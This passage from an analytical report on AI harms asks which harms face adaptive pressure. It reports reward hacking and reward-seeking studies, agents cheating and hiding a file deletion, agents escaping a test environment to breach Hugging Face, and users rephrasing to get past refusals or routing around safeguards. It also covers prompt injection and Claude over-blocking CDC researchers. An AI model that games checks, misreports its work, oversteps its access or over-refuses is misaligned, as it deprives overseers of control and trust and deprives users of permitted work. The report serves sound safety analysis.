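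The first cause is statistical. A model that learns to imitate text can't work out arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from a general pattern. Kalai and Vempala showed in earlier work that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if everything in the training data is true.

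Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rules discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. This is true even of a random guess at someone's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

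The researchers looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions that answer might still score lower than a fairly good one containing false statements. They argue that adding a separate test for hallucinations would do little while most other tests continued to reward guessing.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

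p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Scoring rule | 30% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduction | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| One point off for an error (t = 50%) | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Nine points off for an error (t = 90%) | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

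The mathematics shows which answers earn the most points, but not how much of the problem the scoring rules cause. Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under the new rule and measure the change. Companies may not train directly on these tests, but they have good reason to choose training methods that raise their scores.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, does distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

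Recent models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All three companies face much the same public tests, so the incentive to guess evidently doesn't fully determine how often a model guesses. The figures don't show what Google did differently.

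A model can have a low hallucination rate and still be unreliable. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 40, while another answers 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on eight of the other 80. The first model's hallucination rate is 50% and the second's is only 10%, but 75% of the first model's answers are right, compared with 71% of the second's. A company that trained only to lower the hallucination rate could produce a model that declines to answer almost everything.

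### Cheating on tasks

Models also learn from automatic checks of their work. For example, software may run tests on a program the model has written and reward the model if they all pass. Reward hacking is cheating to pass such a check instead of doing the task properly, for instance by changing the tests. A model may also learn a more general habit called reward-seeking, in which its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences.

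This is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models had learned about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

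They trained two versions of each copy on invented articles, memos and other documents. One version learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. This contrast matters because a model that had learned only about the grader might assume everyone wanted the same thing.

Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often each version broke that promise.

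| Stage of training | Learned that the grader rewards finishing | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test that involved falsifying reports. They also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users and the leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

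These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The released o3 had safety training that these copies lacked, so the 87% does not estimate how often the released model would break a promise. The training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The comparison between early and late copies is more informative than any single rate.

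Released models still cheat, some of them very often. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

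GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. As with guessing, the range suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. These rates are averages over the scenarios, so a model with a low rate could still cheat often on one kind of task.

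Cheating can harm people outside the test. InternetUA describes how OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and no criminal had planned the intrusion.

Agents that work together can also copy each other's cheating, much as spammers share a message that gets past a filter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. A company that leaves rejected work where other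 agents can read it may therefore spread the cheating method.

### What the developer can change

A company can change its own reward signals, retrain the model or restore an earlier version, but it can't change a spammer's incentives. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, the restored model did not develop new ways to flatter people in response. A company can also check its training records and saved copies of the model to see when a fault appeared.

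Better measurement can make a fault easier to correct. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into programming tasks, so that software can count how often a model cheats without a person or another model judging. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. A test that plays no part in training or in choosing between versions is more likely to reveal a fault that those processes have encouraged. However, using a safeguard's signal as a training target can make the signal unreliable, because the model may learn to satisfy it without losing the harmful behaviour.

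The developer's control also has commercial limits. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets six right. Under ordinary scoring, the model that guesses gets 76 and the other gets 70. A company can change its own scoring, but a model that doesn't guess will still score lower in public rankings until the people who run them change theirs. A company may also lose customers who prefer flattery if it makes its chatbot less flattering and a competitor doesn't.

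### Whether training counts as an adversary

Training is not an adaptive opponent, so it is reasonable to object to calling it an adversary. It has no goal of getting past a safeguard, can't open a new account and stops when the developer stops it. A company that thought of sycophancy as an attack might waste effort on secrecy or on identifying culprits.

But even without an opponent, a fault's rate can change and an old test can become unreliable. Anyone who repeatedly selects for a high score also selects for whatever raises the score by mistake. Developers can expect this wherever they train on a measure or use it to choose between versions, whoever the users are.

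The objection is weaker for a reward-seeking model. Its behaviour can depend on whether a grader is present and what that grader rewards, so good results under observation may not carry over to unobserved work, even if the model doesn't want to cause harm.

Identity checks and account bans don't fix any of these faults, because users don't cause them. For sycophancy and guessing, the main remedies are to correct the reward, test separately for the unwanted behaviour and be ready to withdraw an update. An agent that might cheat also needs limits on its access, such as blocks on deleting certain files or entering certain networks. These limits work even if the developer hasn't found the flaw in the reward. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training, while the developer can still change what the model learns.

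## Which AI harms face optimisation pressure

A company that wants to reduce a harm has to know whether anyone is searching for mistakes in its safeguards. If nobody is, correcting past failures should prevent most future ones. Six questions help predict whether someone will search, and how fast.

1. Who gains from a miss? A harm can have many victims and still leave nobody with a reason to look for misses.
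2. Can they see the result? A spammer who can't tell which messages arrived learns little from sending them.
3. Can they retry cheaply? Free retries make even a very low miss rate easy to exploit.
4. Can they share what works? One person's search can then serve thousands of others.
5. Do they have substitutes? People who can easily switch to another model may do that instead of looking for a jailbreak, which reduces the pressure on the safeguard but not necessarily the harm.
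6. Is there evidence that they have adapted? The other five answers predict pressure, and this one checks the prediction.

The most direct evidence of optimisation pressure is a change in what people do after a safeguard blocks them or a company alters the safeguard. This evidence is scarce because it requires a record of the same people's behaviour before and after, and often only the company has one. Two weaker kinds of evidence are easy to confuse with it. Jailbreaks by researchers show that a skilled person can get past a model's safeguards. Observed malicious use shows that real people want to do harm, but some of them may never have been refused.

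The last column of the table shows where each harm is placed and how well the evidence supports that placement. Support is weak where the placement rests mainly on reasoning from the first five questions.

| Harm | Who gains from a miss? | See the result? | Retry cheaply? | Share what works? | Substitutes? | Adapted? | Placing and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Weapon-makers, poisoners | Partly, since instructions need testing | Until banned | Yes, at some risk | Books, weaker models | Yes, but intent unclear | Adversarial, moderate |
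| Cyberattack | Criminals, states, activists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other models and tools | Yes | Adversarial, strong |
| Scams | Criminals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Human writers, other models | Yes, often to other safeguards | Adversarial, strong |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Makers, sellers, abusers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open-weight models | Little direct evidence | Adversarial, weak to moderate |
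| Political manipulation | Governments, paid firms | Partly | Yes | Yes | Human writers, local models | Yes | Adversarial, strong |
| Prompt injection | Thieves, vandals | Often | Yes | Yes | Ordinary hacking | A few cases | Adversarial, moderate |
| Planted material | Sellers, propagandists | Yes, by asking the chatbot | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Advertising | Little direct evidence | Adversarial, weak |
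| Self-harm | Nobody, though some users want the answer | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Other chatbots, websites | Disputed | Non-adversarial, moderate |
| Delusion and emotional reliance | Rarely anyone | Often unnoticed | Yes | Sometimes | Other chatbots | Little direct evidence | Non-adversarial, weak |
| Minors evading age checks | The minor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other services | Indirect evidence | Adversarial, weak |
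| Made-up facts | Rarely anyone | Often unnoticed | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | No, apart from training | Non-adversarial, strong |
| Bias | Rarely anyone deliberately | Rarely | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Little direct evidence | Non-adversarial, weak |
| Accidental privacy leaks | Nobody | Rarely | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not by definition | Non-adversarial, weak |

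### How a small minority can cause half the misses

Adaptive opponents can cause a large share of the damage even if they are a tiny share of the people involved. Suppose 10,000 people each try to do something harmful with a chatbot. One percent of them adapt to its safeguards and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 1% of the time. The 100 who adapt succeed in 90 cases and the other 9,900 in 99, so the 1% who adapt account for 48% of the successful attempts.

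In general, if a is the share of people who adapt, s their success rate and m the miss rate for everyone else, the adaptive group's share of the misses is

(a × s) / [a × s + (1 − a) × m].

The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Misses, people who adapt | Misses, everyone else | Share from people who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| The company halves the miss rate for everyone else | 90 | 49.5 | 65% |
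| Each person who adapts makes ten harmful requests instead of one | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| The safeguard misses 20% of everyone else's cases | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |

Halving the ordinary miss rate prevents about a quarter of all misses, but adversaries, whom the improvement didn't affect, then account for a larger share of the misses that remain. Improving a safeguard can therefore make a category of harm more adversarial.

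The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health is closer to the last row. It usually failed to appear when it should have, and when a safeguard misses that many ordinary cases, deliberate evasion is a minor part of the problem.

### Cyberattack

Google describes an attacker who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a computer system they had already compromised. When Gemini declined, the attacker gave an innocent reason for the request and received useful help. Over the next several weeks, the attacker used the same excuse for other work, including phishing, until Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved. This is direct evidence of adaptation, although we can't tell from a single case how many other attackers gave up after a refusal.

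Some attackers have automated the work of adapting to defences. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group was using AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Each new detection used to give defenders time, because attackers had to do this work themselves. Anthropic now thinks that capable attackers can, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders respond. The group was adapting to security products rather than to Claude's refusals, but attackers could use the same automation to search for jailbreaks.

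Google reports that attackers also adapt to account controls, using automated registration and a succession of accounts to get past usage limits. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. Researchers have also repeatedly jailbroken models for hacking requests, so all three kinds of evidence support classing cyberattack as an adversarial harm.

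### Scams

Scammers learn whether an attempt has worked when the victim replies or pays. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT in apparent attempts to defraud people. In February 2026 OpenAI reported another operation, a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

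Much of what these scammers asked for would have looked harmless, because honest businesses also request translations, help with a website and analysis of their accounts. Someone who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". People who get what they want from ordinary requests have little reason to look for a jailbreak.

Opponents may put more effort into getting past other safeguards. According to Anthropic, a studio that used Claude to play thousands of invented people designed its dating apps to pass app store reviews and to keep the stores from linking them to one another. It also paid real people to make video calls, which reassured suspicious users. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Those users weren't trying to evade anything, but the studio,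 which wrote Claude's instructions, was an opponent.

Scams as a whole face strong optimisation pressure, but a chatbot's refusals may face little. Losing access to a chatbot may not stop a scam. In October 2025 OpenAI found that the groups it banned had repeatedly added AI to their existing ways of working, so many could presumably go back to doing without it.

### Political manipulation

Some people who run covert influence campaigns change their requests after a refusal. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking user who produced propaganda in the Central African Republic. The user wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out the political bias in a system for scoring staff, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

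Others prepare for enforcement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese group whose plans for Facebook included backup accounts and repeated testing of topics, formats and audiences.

A campaign can adapt to safeguards and still fail to find an audience. Investigators grade campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale, where Category One covers activity that stays on a single platform. OpenAI put the Chinese group in that category. Anthropic put a French advertising agency's network in Category Two because its articles, at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages, had attracted little visible response. A radio station that broadcast the campaign's material every day helped the campaign in the Central African Republic reach Category Four.

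How a campaign distributes its material seems to matter more than whether AI wrote it. In a Russian-linked case, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the difference was probably due mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Political manipulation is clearly adversarial, but social platforms may be able to limit the damage more effectively than chatbot refusals. Anthropic often disrupts campaigns before they build an audience, so its cases may understate what a finished campaign could achieve.

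### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

Someone who wants a sexual image of a particular person can see immediately whether a model has produced one, and can retry and share methods that work. Rescorla writes that existing models can make realistic explicit images of children and of people who haven't consented. Sophisticated users can choose open-weight models without restrictions, and detection of AI-generated child abuse material remains imperfect.

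These are good reasons to expect adaptation, but they don't measure it. Open-weight models may even reduce the pressure on commercial safeguards, since determined users can switch to them. The people who remain may include teenagers who want to humiliate a classmate but would give up after one refusal. If impulsive users like these cause most of the harm, the category is less adversarial than the table suggests, and simple refusals could prevent much of the harm. A company could investigate this by tightening its filter and counting how many blocked users rephrase their requests, though it would also need to know how many went elsewhere.

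### Prompt injection and planted material

Most of the high success rates for prompt injection come from researchers' tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these controlled demonstrations with the instructions that site owners, contributors and attackers place on real web pages.

Google searched for these instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. According to Kovacs, it looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Google found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation and some malicious instructions. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that most authors seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, without using the advanced methods described in recent research.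 The number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

More people may have started trying, so that increase isn't evidence of adaptation. Google's method could also miss adaptation. Like a static test, a search for known patterns misses attackers who adopt new wording. An archive of public web pages also excludes emails and private documents.

Individual cases show more determined opponents. Anthropic reports that the group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days had earlier used prompt injection to extract passwords and API keys from an AI vendor's testing system. During the four days, it reused one successful method with small changes for each target. The OECD article on incident reporting lists a case from the AI Incident Database in which fraudulent prompts allegedly made an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether.

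Planted material needn't contain any instructions. A seller can publish flattering reviews, or a propagandist can publish false news, hoping that a chatbot will find and repeat it. They can then check whether it worked by questioning the chatbot. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists search engine manipulation among the malicious aims that Google and the security company Forcepoint identified.

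People have long tried to influence search engines in similar ways. The OECD's examples of attacks include a hate campaign that allegedly caused Google's image search to return antisemitic pictures for "Jewish baby strollers". The French advertising agency designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, and other influence campaigns passed claims through several outlets to make them look independently confirmed. A chatbot that searches the web could mistake those outlets for separate sources. People clearly have the motive and opportunity to plant material for chatbots to find, but these cases don't show anyone changing it after an AI company improved its defences, so they are only weak evidence that this harm faces optimisation pressure.

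### Biological and chemical misuse

Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Their success rates reached 88%.

Ordinary users have also asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Hundreds have done so since the summer of 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. The company said most of the requests concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The number of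 people who asked doesn't show how many intended harm, or how many reworded their request after a refusal.

The most direct evidence of adaptation comes from the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude and later switched to more permissive models for biology. Anthropic found that the platform's developer had also written a test that used requests Claude normally refuses and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for these changes, which the developer had described as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

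The developer clearly adapted to the safeguard, but by avoiding it rather than defeating it. The case shows that biology safeguards face optimisation pressure. It does not show that the pressure comes from people trying to build weapons, since the scientists using the platform may have meant no harm.

### Few attackers or poor detection?

Companies have published very little evidence of anyone using a chatbot to build a biological weapon. This may be because few people are trying, or because chatbots don't yet help them much. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. Anthropic says its own cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In *Anthropic says it blocked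 possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips calls the 35 projects potentially concerning, which sounds more alarming than Anthropic's account.

The other explanation is that companies fail to recognise the most capable attackers. Anthropic considers open malice a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, because a careful attacker would present the work as ordinary research. Even the scientists doing the work may not know its purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

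How much a lack of detected attackers proves depends on how good the detection is. If N groups are misusing a model and the company has an independent chance q of detecting each, the chance that it detects none is

(1 − q)^N.

If there are ten groups, the company would miss them all 0.1% of the time with a 50% chance of detecting each, and 60% of the time with a 5% chance. Suppose someone initially thinks ten groups and no groups are equally likely. If the company finds nothing, that person should put the chance of ten groups at about 0.1% with the higher detection rate and 37% with the lower one.

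A company could estimate q by hiring scientists to carry out realistic but harmless projects without telling its monitoring staff, then counting how many the staff notice. The estimate would be too high if real attackers hid their work more carefully than the hired scientists did.

A company has to decide how much to block without knowing how many attackers there are. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that used only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing a feasible protocol is still much easier than carrying it out.

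The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who wants companies to give only trusted researchers access to models this capable. But excessive caution can also obstruct legitimate research. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the company's models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of obstructing health researchers.

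Suppose that excessive blocking causes ten deaths a year by slowing medical research, and that a biological attack would kill a million people. Blocking would then save lives on average if it reduced the yearly chance of an attack by more than one in 100,000, a change too small for anyone to measure. Supporters of strict safeguards can therefore reasonably act without having seen many attackers, but critics can object that the same argument would justify almost any restriction.

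### Self-harm, delusion and emotional reliance

The UK AI Security Institute reports that more than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A fault in how chatbots respond to distress can therefore affect many people without anyone trying to trigger it. The best-measured failures, such as the missing crisis banner, occurred without anyone trying to evade safeguards. The OECD lists an allegation that a Character.ai chatbot influenced a teenager towards suicide as an accidental incident rather than an attack.

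Some users persist after a refusal, and the parties to lawsuits disagree about what this means. In February 2026 OpenAI said that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. It asked people to reserve judgement while the facts emerged in court.

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 sued OpenAI. In its answer, OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that he had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI designed it to work. These are the parties' claims, not findings of fact.

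Self-harm wouldn't become an adversarial category even if a user did get around a safeguard. A person in crisis can see each reply and easily try again, so the safeguard does face some optimisation pressure. But that person doesn't benefit from its failure and is unlikely to supply a method to thousands of others. A company can expect this persistence and test for it with long conversations. If the safeguard failed without any effort by the user, the failure is an ordinary miss.

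Lawsuits can't show how common either situation is, because the people who sue are not a random sample. A company could learn more by randomly sampling conversations that contain dangerous replies and counting how many include an earlier refusal. Until someone publishes such figures, this classification has only moderate support. People who are ill can also evade safeguards together, as users did when they invented new spellings for banned eating disorder hashtags.

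There is less evidence about delusion and emotional reliance. Someone whose chatbot agrees with a delusion may not see the agreement as a failure, and so has no reason to report it. A user who is attached to a chatbot may object when the company makes it less affectionate, and look for a more affectionate one. That would be displacement, but the original harm can occur without anyone evading a safeguard. Training and product metrics that reward pleasing replies probably create more pressure than users do.

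### Minors and age checks

A teenager trying to get past an age check is much like an adaptive opponent, able to see whether an attempt has worked, try again and tell friends. When Britain began requiring age checks for online pornography in July 2025, companies that sell VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, reported a surge in British customers. This suggests that users adapted quickly, but many of the customers may have been adults who objected to the checks, and the requirement wasn't aimed at chatbots.

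Whether a harm appears to face optimisation pressure also depends on how its category is named. "Minors evading age checks" is adversarial by definition, but the harm that matters is minors receiving unsuitable replies. Some of these minors may be using a service that has no age check, or one that has mistaken them for adults. If most of the harm happens this way, extending checks to more services and making them more accurate would help more than making them harder to evade.

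### Made-up facts, bias and privacy leaks

Made-up facts are clearly non-adversarial, because a person who asks a factual question normally wants a correct answer. Scoring rules that reward guessing can make such errors more common. But if somebody plants a false claim for a chatbot to repeat, the error belongs with planted material. No deception was needed in another of the OECD's examples, where a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate and officials fined an unrelated driver.

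Bias usually arises without anyone trying to get it past a test. It is also hard for the people affected to notice, because a rejected job applicant can't tell how the model would have treated someone else with the same qualifications. Applicants may adapt to a hiring model by changing their CVs, and if some groups know more about how the model works, their changes could create a new bias. The case for placing bias among the harms that face little optimisation pressure is weak, because it doesn't rest on a measurement of how much bias arises in this way.

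An accidental privacy leak occurs when, for instance, a chatbot reveals somebody's phone number to a user who didn't ask for it. Such leaks have no adaptive opponent by definition, because "accidental" excludes deliberate attempts to extract personal data, so classifying them this way reveals little about privacy leaks in general. An accident can also show others how to cause the same leak on purpose. The OECD article recommends a clear way to move a report from safety staff to security staff when nobody yet knows whether an incident has exposed a weakness an attacker could exploit.
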